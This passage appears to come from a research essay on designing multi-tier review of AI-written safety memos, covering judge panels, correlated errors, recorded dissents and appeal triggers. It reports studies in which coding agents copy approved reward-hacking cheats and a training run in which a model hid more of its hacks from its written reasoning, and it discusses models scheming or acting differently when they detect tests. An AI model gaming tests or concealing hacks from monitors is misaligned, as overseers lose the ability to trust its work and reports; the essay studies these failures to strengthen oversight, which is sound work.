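The measure on question answering was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On three datasets, the panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, while GPT-4 scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. But the best small model on each dataset scored 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873 by itself. Most of the panel's lead came from having good small judges, and voting added little.

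GPT-4 was also a poor judge for this task, which only required checking whether an answer matched a reference. Verga and colleagues suspected that it brought in too much outside knowledge. When they told it not to overthink, its score on the first dataset rose from 0.627 to 0.725. Voting helped more with ranking chatbots, where the panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the public's, compared with 0.883 for its best members.

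Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. Verga and colleagues compared a panel to a single large model outside it, while Kohli compared a panel to its own best member. A panel cancels one model's quirks, such as a preference for its own answers, but not a mistake that most of its members make.

A panel is also useful when nobody knows which judge is best. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that on one task, a plain average of all the judges scored 0.58, against 0.63 for the best single judge. Weighting the judges raised the score to 0.65, and choosing a new jury for each item did better still. In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether a summary stuck to its source, but among the weakest at judging whether it was complete, so reviewers should qualify separately for each tier's question.

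Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that panels could improve consistency by up to 15%. A consistent judge keeps its preference when the answers are swapped and does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is useful, but a panel can be consistently wrong. Panels may also add almost nothing when single judges are already accurate. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed three-model juries in *SLMJury* from small judges that were right about 89% of the time, and voting raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points.

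Three models from different companies are enough for a first tier. They give some protection against one model's quirks, and at Kohli's correlation a fourth and fifth would together add less than a third of a vote. None of them should come from the company whose model wrote the memo, because Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate weaker models, especially those from their own company.

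### How a higher tier should differ

A second tier of more models answering the same question will mostly repeat the first tier's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tried this arrangement in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They first used "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, to rate essays, dialogues and other work. They then sent the cases where the decision model was unsure to an ordinary language model.

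The best of these two-stage arrangements was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off for "unsure". The cases that stayed at the first stage explain why. Rao and Callison-Burch compared 84 of one decision model's most confident mistakes with the verdicts of three language models. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 repeated the mistake, about twice as many as independent errors would produce. Larger models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many. Some of these mistakes may reflect rating conventions that the human raters followed but nobody wrote down for the models. Still, the arrangement usually matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

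A different design was not enough, so a higher tier needs a different job from the lower tier. Its reviewers can answer a different question, use different information and methods, and work without knowing what the lower tier decided.

A second panel is more likely to find the flaw in the ten-study memo if it is asked to list everything that all ten studies depend on. If it is asked whether the memo is right, it is likely to repeat the first panel's answer. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, a working system of AI agents that designs algorithms and proves that they work. Its reviewers have different jobs. One looks for gaps in the proof, another checks whether the result is new, a third is a general sceptic and a fourth compares the proof with the code. The system found an error in a published proof about data privacy and constructed a counterexample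 with three items. The paper reports case studies, so it does not show how much the separate roles contributed.

Reviewers can also judge opposite claims in separate sessions. For example, one claim might be that the chance of scheming, given the evidence, is below 1%, and the other that it is 1% or more. A reviewer who accepts both has made a mistake, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to find a minimum rate of shared error. The check misses any reviewer who consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

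*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for giving review tiers different information. Three small models judged factual claims, some of which contained a wrong number. Working from memory, a majority accepted 43% of the false claims, and all three accepted 20%. Checking only the claims the models disagreed on would have missed that 20%. When the models received a trusted reference for each claim, they accepted none of the false ones.

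Realistic references worked less well. On scientific claims, a crude search tool cut the share of false claims accepted from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted fell from 60% to around 30%. References also didn't help with claims that contradicted themselves. When the models judged all of those claims against references, they accepted 14% of the false ones, compared with about 1% when they worked from memory.

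Nobody can look up whether the successor model is scheming, but a higher tier can read material that the memo only summarises, such as test transcripts and records of the model's training. These may show, for example, that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Reading them will not by itself correct a bad inference. Agreement at the first tier should not end the review of a release memo, because Zhou and Lin found the most dangerous errors among unanimous approvals.

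A formal check uses a different method, in which the reviewer writes the argument as mathematics or code. In the running example, writing out the calculation behind the 0.02% figure makes the hidden assumption an explicit line that somebody has to defend. A computer can then check the steps, but not whether the assumption is true.

A literature search can find results that the memo left out, including experiments in which models behaved differently when they recognised that they were being tested. A human specialist brings experience that the models may lack. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same items are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models, though the estimate treats the people as interchangeable. Specialists trained in the same field can also share blind spots.

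**Reviewers of a memo should reach their own view before they see the lower tier's verdict**, because AI agents readily copy what they see others get away with. This differs from appeals courts, where judges read the decision they are reviewing.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and were told not to write code just to get past it. In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

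In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the cheat was approved. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, and 82% did if it was labeled "accepted".

Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. Separation reduced this effect. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

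This evidence is indirect because Vaid studied agents writing code. An agent that sees a cheat learns how to pass, while a reviewer who sees a verdict learns only what somebody concluded. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But separating the tiers takes little effort, so each tier should start in a new session without access to the lower tier's working record. Its reviewers should write down a provisional judgement, then read the lower tier's objections without names or vote counts, and see the verdict last.

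Second-tier reviewers can't be completely blind to the first tier's decision, because receiving a memo suggests that the first tier passed it. Occasionally sending up a rejected memo makes that inference less reliable and also shows how often the first tier rejects good work.

### Three tiers for the ten-study memo

The scheme below applies these choices to the running example. Its staffing and costs are untested estimates. A hold is a decision that nobody may rely on a memo until reviewers settle an open question about it.

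| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does each study support what the memo says about it? | What do all ten studies depend on, and does the conclusion follow? | Is the remaining risk low enough to release the model? |
| Reviewers | Three models from different companies | Two human specialists and a model that did not serve at tier 1 | Three named people who answer for the decision, one from outside the developer |
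| Material | The memo and the ten studies | Also test transcripts, training records and a literature search | Also tier 2's findings and any new experiments |
| Powers | Return the memo for correction or pass it on | Narrow the conclusion, request an experiment, impose a hold, or accept the memo for uses other than a release | Approve or refuse the release, set conditions, or reverse tier 2 |
| Cost per memo | About $60 | 16 hours of specialists' time, plus computing | 48 hours of senior people's time |

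The tier 1 figure assumes that the memo and studies total 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), that each model reads them ten times, and that a million tokens cost $10. Each specialist works for one day at tier 2, and each person works for two days at tier 3.

At tier 1, the three models work separately. Each compares the memo's account of every study with the study itself and writes down the strongest objection it can find. Suppose they notice that one study tested an earlier version of the model. They return the memo, the AI system that wrote it corrects the passage, and all three then pass the memo. They still miss the shared assumption, as any study-by-study check would.

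At tier 2, each specialist independently lists what the ten studies have in common. The model searches for contrary results and turns the risk estimate into code. One specialist notices the assumption of a stable character, and allowing a 10% chance that the assumption is false raises the estimated risk to the 2.5% calculated earlier. The panel imposes a hold and asks for an experiment comparing the model's behaviour when it recognises a test with its behaviour when it does not.

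If the results lower the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 2%, the risk of scheming falls to about 0.5%. Tier 3 then has to decide whether 0.5% is acceptable, how far to trust a number that rests on several rough guesses, and whether to limit the model's use until more evidence arrives. These decisions depend on the consequences of being wrong as well as the quality of the argument, so tiers 1 and 2 have no power to make them.

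A memo can still reach tier 3 with its flaw intact if both specialists assume a stable character and the search finds no reason to doubt it. Asking directly for shared assumptions makes this less likely, but nobody has measured by how much.

Most memos will not need all three tiers. Suppose a developer produces 100 memos a month, sends 20 to tier 2, and sends two of those on to tier 3. Tier 1 costs $6,000, and the other two tiers take 416 hours of people's time, the equivalent of two to three full-time jobs. Sending every memo to tier 2 would take 1,600 hours at that tier alone, or about ten full-time jobs.

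## Recording minority opinions

In the running example, suppose the other two reviewers at tier 2 outvote the specialist who objects that all ten studies assume a stable character. The memo then goes to tier 3 with its risk estimate of 0.02% unchanged. Unless someone writes the objection down, the three people who decide on the release may never learn of it.

### From first verdict to written dissent

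Nobody has tested the following steps as a whole, though several studies support parts of them.

1. Each reviewer works alone and writes a verdict, the probability that the memo's conclusion is correct, and the reasons. A coordinator without a vote collects these first opinions and releases none until all are in.
2. The reviewers read one another's reasons without names, discuss them, and see the verdicts last.
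3. Each reviewer writes a final verdict and probability. Anyone who has changed position names the fact or argument that caused the change.
4. The panel votes. A reviewer who disagrees with the decision writes a dissent, and the majority replies in a few sentences.
5. The coordinator attaches the dissent to the memo. Every later citation of the memo carries a one-line version, such as "Memo 31 (passed 2–1; dissent: no study tests whether the model has a stable character)".

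The record keeps both first and final positions because people change their minds for good and bad reasons. If the specialist drops the objection after a colleague points to an eleventh study that tested the assumption, the discussion has worked. If the specialist drops it without giving a reason, the objection stays open in the record, even though nobody votes for it any longer.

The one-line version is for readers who never open the memo. An AI system writing a later memo might copy only the figure of 0.02%. Software can prevent this by rejecting any citation that lacks the line. When new evidence settles the dispute, the coordinator replaces the line with the outcome.

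### The dissent template

A dissent has four fields. The right-hand column shows what the outvoted specialist would write.

| Field | What it contains | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim disputed | One sentence from the memo | "Ten reassuring studies reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.02%." |
| Reason | Why the claim may be false, with a probability if possible | All ten studies assume that one stable character governs the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. None of them tests this. If there is a 10% chance that it is false, the risk is about 2.5%. |
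| Evidence that would settle it | A result that would make the reviewer withdraw the dissent, and one that would confirm it | Compare the model's behaviour when it recognises a test with its behaviour when it does not. Similar behaviour would lower the 10% to about 2%. Clearly worse behaviour when it sees no test would confirm the dissent. |
| What depends on it | Decisions and memos that would change if the dissent is right | The release decision, any memo that cites the 0.02% figure, and the plan to let this model help assess its successor. |

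Above these fields, the coordinator adds the reviewer's first and final probabilities and the panel's vote.

The third field is the hardest to fill in for conceptual work, because there may be no experiment to propose. In that case, the reviewer can describe an argument that would change their mind, or write "none known". Writing "none known" is also useful, because tier 3 then knows that waiting for more evidence will not help.

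### What a vote leaves out

A majority vote can discard correct minority answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote failed on about 48 questions, and on about 43 of those at least one model had chosen the correct answer.

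The losing answers were hard to spot because, when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 98.4% is close to what random guessing would produce, since at least one of 15 people guessing among four options would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Some of the lone correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and a list of answers alone doesn't show which ones. Lone dissenters are also right more often on some panels than on others.

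Readers can check a dissent if it gives reasons. In this test, the models had to justify their choice and explain why they rejected each other option, so a lawyer could have looked up the law behind a minority answer. But the reasons can also be wrong. In a separate set of written answers, Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal rules models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. A dissent therefore needs the same checks as the memo it criticises.

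### What discussion leaves out

Discussion among AI agents often makes review worse, even though it lets reviewers explain what the others missed. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured which facts agents kept mentioning as they discussed 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories. They broke each case into short facts and marked those that could change a reader's judgement, about eight per case. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, yes or no, to a question about the case. The agents then discussed the question for three rounds, and after each round another model checked which facts still appeared in their messages.

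When agents running on GPT-4.1 discussed news stories and could all read one another's messages, 68% of the important facts had disappeared from every agent's message by the third round. When the same agents revised their messages three times without reading the others', they lost only 19%. Across three models and three ways of connecting the agents, the loss ranged from 22% to 72%. The facts that survived were more general than those that disappeared. This is a problem for dissents, because a good objection often depends on a specific detail.

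The agents' answers also became more alike. Wan and colleagues measured this with stance entropy. If *p* is the share of agents answering yes, the entropy is:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The disagreement measure is highest when the agents split evenly and zero when they all agree. For GPT-4.1, it fell with every round. The winning answer matched the one the underlying model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases. This suggests that the agents were partly returning to a shared default instead of combining their separate information.

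Telling agents to be stubborn kept their answers further apart but did little to preserve the facts. A group that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 preserved 60% of the important facts in news stories. Groups using only one of these models preserved 32%, 65% and 72% when all agents could read one another, so the mixed group did little better than the average of the single-model groups.

Part of the loss comes from the set-up, because each agent had to leave things out to fit its updated view into a single paragraph, and had no permanent record to return to. A panel that asks its members for a joint summary creates the same conditions. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared ledger of evidence and tracking caveats explicitly. The first opinions in step 1 do this with little extra work, because a fact that drops out of the discussion is still in the file.

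A persistent minority can also mislead a group. In another test, one agent received false information and argued for the opposite answer. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these falsehoods when given the full article, yet 59% of the groups' final outputs contained the false claim. Reviewers should be able to check a dissent against the source material before they discuss it.

### Three designs that failed

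In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) tried to get small AI models (7 to 9 billion parameters) to reconsider their views without simply giving in. Seven evaluators running on these models each ranked three policy options based on an assigned value, such as security or simplicity.

In one design, the evaluators read summaries of each other's criticisms. They tended to move to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had originally supported. In another, each evaluator read only the criticism from an opposing value, but even one relevant counter-argument often made it switch. In a third, the evaluators reread their own reasoning and checked whether it fitted their assigned value, and none of them changed a vote in ten test runs.

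Sela concludes that models of this size either fully keep or fully abandon their position. Larger models may do better, but the study did not test them as evaluators. A developer can test a reviewer model by giving it a correct objection to defend, then showing it a weak reply. A model that gives up the objection can still supply a first opinion, but it should not take part in the discussion. The three models at tier 1 already work separately, so this restriction matters mainly at tier 2.

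Using different models worked better than any of the three designs. Sela ran 120 deliberations on two policy questions and measured how strongly the evaluators' first choices clustered, on a scale where a 3–2–2 split scores 14% and a unanimous choice by all seven scores 100%. Replacing a single model with seven different ones lowered the average from 70.9% to 46.1% on a question about child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on a question about housing. On the housing question, public housing won 23 of 25 runs with a single model. With seven models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, deregulation won 3, and 5 were ties.

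These figures measure variety, not correctness. Nobody can say which housing policy was correct, and random answers would also lower the concentration. Sela matched each model to a value whose vocabulary it used often, which may have increased the variety. The result supports using different models to generate objections in memo review, but it doesn't show that the extra objections are good.

### Keeping each reviewer's reading

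*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) offers a better pattern for recording minority opinions. In the study, four models sorted 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models were 93% to 96% accurate at telling whether a comment supported the rule. But when they described each comment's main argument in their own words, all four gave the same theme for only 18 comments, and they gave three or four different themes for 987.

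When the models chose from a list of 17 themes written by experts, the number of comments on which they all agreed rose to 377. They still matched a human reader's choice of theme only 41% to 70% of the time, so the list removed much of the disagreement without making the answers reliable. A fixed menu of objections would have the same effect on a review panel, and it would leave out any objection that nobody had foreseen. The claim and reason fields in the dissent template are therefore free text.

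Najera and colleagues also ran a two-stage exercise on 40 comments. The four models and a human annotator labelled each comment independently, then saw other labels and could revise their own. Every label stayed on record with the name of whoever gave it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each kept their first label for 31 comments and adopted another participant's for the other nine. Llama 3.3 changed its label for 17 comments, and 12 of its new labels had not appeared in the first stage. The human annotator changed 21 labels, and nine of the replacements had not appeared in the first stage.

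In one of these changes, a good discussion led the annotator to a reading that none of the models had proposed at either stage. A trainee dietitian had written in support of the rule, and the annotator's first label was about the health of less affluent people. One of the models quoted a passage that persuaded the annotator this was too narrow, and the new label covered the whole population's health.

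The exercise had one annotator and did not measure whether the revised labels were better. Also, a public comment can support several readings at once, while the model in the ten-study memo either is or is not scheming. Reviewers of memos should therefore preserve each other's readings and then try to settle which is right.

### Why reviewers keep quiet

Reviewers who disagree may choose not to dissent, even when the procedure allows it. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), Epstein, Landes and Posner describe "dissent aversion", which leads judges to join decisions they disagree with. Writing a dissent takes effort and makes work for colleagues, who may become less willing to cooperate in later cases. In a sample of 1,025 published decisions from federal appeals courts, majority opinions were about 20% longer when a judge dissented. Other judges rarely cited the dissents, so the dissenter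 usually gained little influence.

At least one justice dissented in 62% of the Supreme Court's cases, compared with 2.6% of cases in the appeals courts. Having nine judges on a case instead of three explains only a small part of the gap. If every judge had the same independent chance of dissenting, tripling the number of judges would raise the appeals courts' rate to about 8%. The Supreme Court's cases also leave more room for disagreement, and its workload is lighter. A justice writes 8 to 10 majority opinions a year, while an appeals judge writes 54 on average.

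Votes also tend to move toward the majority. Epstein and colleagues cite figures showing that Justice Byron White switched to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he had first voted with the minority. He moved the other way in only 3.3%. Some of these switches may reflect good arguments, but the final vote alone can't show which ones. Recording the first and final votes, along with the reason for any change, makes it possible to tell.

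Human specialists at tier 2 have similar reasons not to dissent. Each has one day for a memo, so writing a dissent leaves less time for everything else. The developer should pay for that time separately. It should also draw specialists from a large pool, because two people who review together every week have more to lose from a quarrel. This fits the court data, in which dissents were more common in appeals courts with more judges.

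Judges in the majority often revise an opinion to answer a dissent. These revisions make the opinion longer, but they may help later readers decide whether the objection still matters. Step 4 therefore includes a reply from the majority, limited to a few sentences to keep the burden small.

Model reviewers do not have colleagues to offend, but as the discussion experiments show, they can still give up a minority position too easily.

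### Whether to require a dissent

A developer could avoid the problem of silence by requiring at least one dissent on every memo, but experiments with people suggest that assigned disagreement is a poor substitute for sincere disagreement.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people decided how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant saw arguments that appeared to come from other group members, but the researchers had written them in advance. In some groups, one member argued for a much higher amount than the others. The researchers told participants either that this member sincerely held the view or that the experimenter had asked this member to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for their original view.

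In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either did not know the advocate's own opinion, knew it matched the assigned position, or knew it differed. The researchers counted the solutions people proposed and judged their quality. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate. Even an advocate who believed the assigned position had less effect, which suggests that playing the role was part of the problem.

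In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's possible explanation is that people can't really argue with somebody who is pretending. A sincere challenge can also free others to speak, even when the challenger is wrong.

Assigned criticism still has some uses. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and compared two formal methods of disagreement. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which people set a plan against a counter-plan built on opposing assumptions. The study did not test sincere dissent, but its result is relevant to tier 2, which has to find assumptions.

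It isn't clear how far these results apply to AI reviewers, because nobody can confirm that a model sincerely disagrees in the way a person does. A practical substitute is to ask the model for its verdict in a fresh session, without assigning it a side, and see whether it still objects when the wording changes. An objection that appears only when the prompt requires one should be labeled "assigned".

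Requiring dissents also makes the record less informative. Suppose a developer produces 100 memos a month, 20 of them have serious flaws, and reviewers sincerely object to 12 of the flawed memos and 8 of the sound ones. A memo with a dissent then has a 60% chance of being flawed. If every memo must have a dissent, readers can't use dissents to judge which memos are more likely to be flawed, and 80 of the 100 dissents come from reviewers who saw no reason to object. After a few months, people will probably stop reading the dissents.

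The alternative is to allow dissent and require an explanation for silence. A reviewer who agrees with the panel answers two questions:

- Which assumption would change the conclusion most if it were false, and how likely is that?
- What is the strongest objection you considered, and why did you reject it?

In the running example, even a reviewer who accepts the memo might name the assumption of a stable character and put the chance that it is false at 1%. That would raise the estimated risk of scheming to about 0.27%, more than ten times the memo's figure. Tier 3 would then learn the most important fact about the memo, that its estimate depends heavily on this assumption, even though the reviewer had no wish to dissent.

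Explanations for not dissenting can also become boilerplate. "I considered the usual objections and found them unconvincing" should not count as an answer. The coordinator can compare answers across memos and send back any that would fit a different memo just as well. This is easier than detecting an insincere dissent, because an answer has to name something specific in the memo.

Explained silence is the better default. For memos about releasing a model, the developer can also assign a critic whose only job is to look for shared assumptions. The critic's objections go into the file labeled "assigned", and any reviewer who finds one convincing can adopt it as a dissent.

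### Keeping dissents out of training rewards

A developer might want fewer dissents for an innocent reason, such as clearing a backlog of memos. But if it trains reviewers in a way that discourages dissent, they may write fewer objections while the problems remain.

Google saw something similar by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The passage is about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

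During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were about four times as many unmentioned hacks at the end as at the start. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

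This was one small run that was not part of any production model, and it concerned a model's private reasoning, not a review. But the mechanism applies easily to reviews, because training can change what a model writes about a problem more readily than it removes the problem, and a penalty for dissents would act on what the model writes.

A developer could create such a penalty unintentionally by training reviewers to match the panel's final decision. At the error correlation that Kohli measured, two reviewers who barely qualify would both approve about 17% of flawed memos. A third reviewer who correctly rejected those memos would then be penalized in the cases where dissent is most valuable. Rewarding a memo-writing model for unanimous approval could cause similar trouble, because the model could earn the reward by leaving its weakest assumption unstated.

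Rewarding dissents would also be a mistake, because reviewers would learn to invent them. The number, length and tone of dissents should not affect any model's training reward.

A developer can still reward accuracy on memos whose conclusions evidence has since settled. If a reviewer gave probability *p* that a conclusion was correct, the penalty can be (1 − *p*)² if it was correct and *p*² if it was not. A reviewer who really believes the probability is *q* then expects a penalty of:

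q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the reviewer does best by stating the probability it actually believes. For example, if a conclusion turned out to be false, a dissenter who gave it a 40% chance would receive a penalty of 0.16, while a colleague who gave it 95% would receive about 0.90. The number of votes on each side does not affect the penalty. The method works only when something independent of the panel settles whether the conclusion is true, so the panel's own decision must never be used as the answer.

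### When there are too many dissents

Cheap model reviewers can write objections faster than people can deal with them. A developer with 100 memos a month and three tier 1 reviewers per memo would receive 300 objections a month from that tier alone, since each reviewer has to write down the strongest objection it can find. Most would be minor, and a good one could easily get lost among them.

Reading is the smaller part of the cost. At 100 words each, 300 objections take about two hours to read. Investigating each one for half an hour would take 150 hours, close to a full-time job. The coordinator therefore has to merge duplicates and decide which objections deserve attention first. Four rules keep merging from erasing anything important:

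1. Merge two objections only if they dispute the same claim for the same reason and the same evidence would settle both.
2. Keep every original text, with its author's name, beneath the merged version.
3. Ask each author whether the merged version leaves anything out. For a model, do this in a fresh session with its original objection in view.
4. Record how many reviewers raised the point, but do not treat the number as a count of independent votes.

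The third rule exists because discussions tend to lose specific facts. For example, "all ten studies assume a stable character" can turn into the similar-sounding "the studies may not generalise", and readers can then no longer tell which experiment to run.

To rank the objections, the coordinator can recalculate the memo's conclusion as if each one were right, using the dissenter's own probability. In the running example, the specialist's objection moves the risk from 0.02% to 2.5%, so it belongs at the top. Another reviewer might object that one of the ten studies used too few test conversations to count, but dropping that study moves the risk only to 0.05%. A complaint about an outdated definition in the introduction can wait because it leaves the risk unchanged.

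A dissenter could raise an objection's rank by exaggerating its probability, so the coordinator should repeat the calculation with the majority's figure. The objection to the assumption of a stable character still ranks first even at the 1% probability that a sceptical colleague might give it. If a memo contains no numbers, a reviewer who has passed the test of rating objections can judge how much the conclusion would change. If two objections matter about equally, the one that takes fewer resources to settle goes first.

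Ranking by the quality of the writing is riskier. Sela had a stronger model score how faithfully each evaluator reasoned from its assigned value, then gave higher-scoring evaluators more weight. On child welfare, the concentration of first choices fell from 46.1% to 40.8%. On housing it rose from 22.9% to 26.6%, because the two highest-scoring evaluators usually preferred the same option. The rise was small and could be chance, but it shows how a quality score can favour one side when the highest-scoring evaluators happen to agree. Sela recommends reporting both the weighted and unweighted results.

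The ranking should therefore decide only the order in which people deal with objections. The top three appear on the memo's first page, and the rest stay in the file. Each month, someone who did not do the ranking reads ten randomly chosen lower-ranked objections. If even one would have changed a decision, the developer should review how it ranks objections.

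## Deciding when a judgment is appealed and when it is overturned

A recorded dissent changes nothing until somebody acts on it, so the procedure needs rules for sending decided memos to a higher tier and for what that tier may do when it disagrees. Courts rely mostly on the losing party to start an appeal, but memo review needs another way to start one.

### Why courts let the loser appeal

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives an economic reason for letting the losing side start appeals. People who lose in court often know whether the court made a mistake, so when they decide whether to appeal, the higher court hears only a subset of cases, in which errors are more likely. This is less expensive than making every trial more careful, which would add expense to every case.

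The model behind this is short, and Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, restates it. Let an appeal be worth *R*ₑ to a loser if the court made an error and *R*ₙ if it did not. *R*ₑ is larger. If an appeal costs *c*, losers appeal only when there was an error, provided that:

R₍ₑ₎ > c > R₍ₙ₎

If appeals are too cheap for this to hold, a fee can correct the problem, and if they are too expensive, a subsidy can. If *R*ₑ is $60,000, *R*ₙ is $10,000 and an appeal costs $5,000, every loser will appeal. A $20,000 fee raises the cost to $25,000, which deters only the losers whose cases the court decided correctly.

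Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that the sorting defeats itself. If only wronged litigants appeal, a judge can infer from the appeal alone that the lower court erred, and will reverse. The other losing litigants then have a reason to appeal too. Shavell answered that procedural rules should stop judges from drawing this inference, but Schwartz thought judges would have no reason to obey such rules.

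In memo review, the coordinator can make the inference harder to draw. The coordinator should not tell Tier 2 reviewers why they received a memo until they have written their provisional verdicts, and should send them some memos chosen at random.

An AI system that writes memos is a poor substitute for the losing litigant. Nothing prompts it to object when its memo passes, and writing an appeal takes almost no effort when its memo fails. This puts *c* close to zero, so the system could appeal every failure, whether or not the panel was right.

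Other people have some of the missing knowledge. In the running example, the researchers who ran the ten studies would notice if the memo overstated their results. An engineer may have seen the successor model behave differently outside tests. The outvoted specialist has already written down an objection. The coordinator should tell all of them about the decision and let any of them request an appeal.

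An engineer has weaker incentives to appeal than a litigant does. The engineer gives up time and may annoy colleagues, while the benefit of catching an error goes mostly to others. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) suggests a reward where a reversal is worth more to society than to the person appealing. A developer could count successful appeals in staff members' favour at performance reviews. As with dissents, the developer should not reward models for successful appeals in training.

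Appeals may also improve the first decision. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006), the threat of an appeal leads judges to decide more carefully so that nobody has a reason to bring one. The same threat may make human specialists at tier 2 more careful, though some may take less care if they expect somebody else to check their work. A model that starts each review in a new session has no memory of earlier reversals, so they could affect it only through training, where panel decisions must not serve as the correct answers.

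### Six triggers

Nobody has all of the loser's knowledge, so an appeals process needs triggers as well as requests. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that automatically starts an appeal.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split vote | Errors that at least one reviewer noticed | Errors that all the reviewers share |
| Low confidence | Weak memos that every reviewer passed with doubts | Confident mistakes |
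| High stakes | Errors in the memos that could do most harm | Errors in minor memos that later support major decisions |
| New kind of argument | Flaws of a type that the qualification test did not cover | Familiar flaws, and new arguments that look familiar |
| Random sample | Some errors of every kind | Most errors, because it covers few memos |
| Request by a reviewer or staff member | Problems that only someone with outside knowledge can see | Problems that nobody noticed or wanted to raise |

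Low confidence is the least reliable of these because confident mistakes stay at the first tier, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that other models tend to share those mistakes.

The stakes and the type of argument can be hard to judge from the memo itself. The person who plans to use a memo should state its purpose before review starts. If the purpose later changes, for instance when a memo meant to guide an experiment is cited in a release decision, the new use should trigger an appeal. To check whether an argument is new, the coordinator can ask each tier 1 model to name the closest memo in the qualification set. If the three models name unrelated memos or none, the argument counts as new.

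### What a split vote misses

Kohli's test of a nine-model panel shows how much work a split-vote trigger creates and how many errors it misses. The panel's majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset.

| Vote | Items | Majority wrong | Appeals needed per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 681 | 251 | 2.7 |
| Unanimous | 319 | 29 | 11.0 |

Appealing every split would produce 681 appeals and still miss 29 errors. If memos split as often as these items did, 68 of every 100 would go to tier 2. That would take specialists 1,088 hours a month, compared with 320 hours for the 20 memos in the plan above.

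On 22 of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, the models were split between two wrong answers. A higher tier that could only choose between those two answers would get all 22 wrong, so it has to be able to reach a conclusion that none of the models proposed.

Smaller panels miss more errors. The beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated votes, fits Kohli's results well. Given the panel's average error rate of 32% and correlation of 0.391, it predicts that all nine models will be right on 288 items and all nine wrong on 47, and the actual figures were 290 and 51. For a panel of three, like the one at tier 1, it predicts that all three will be wrong on about 135 items. The three would sometimes choose different wrong answers, which would trigger an appeal, but probably not in most cases, because even nine models chose the same wrong answer on more than half of the items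 they all got wrong.

Appeals must therefore include a random sample of unanimous decisions. Checking a tenth of Kohli's unanimous items would require 32 appeals and find about three of the 29 errors, assuming that the higher tier recognises them. This is an inefficient way to catch errors, and its main use is to measure how often unanimous approval is wrong.

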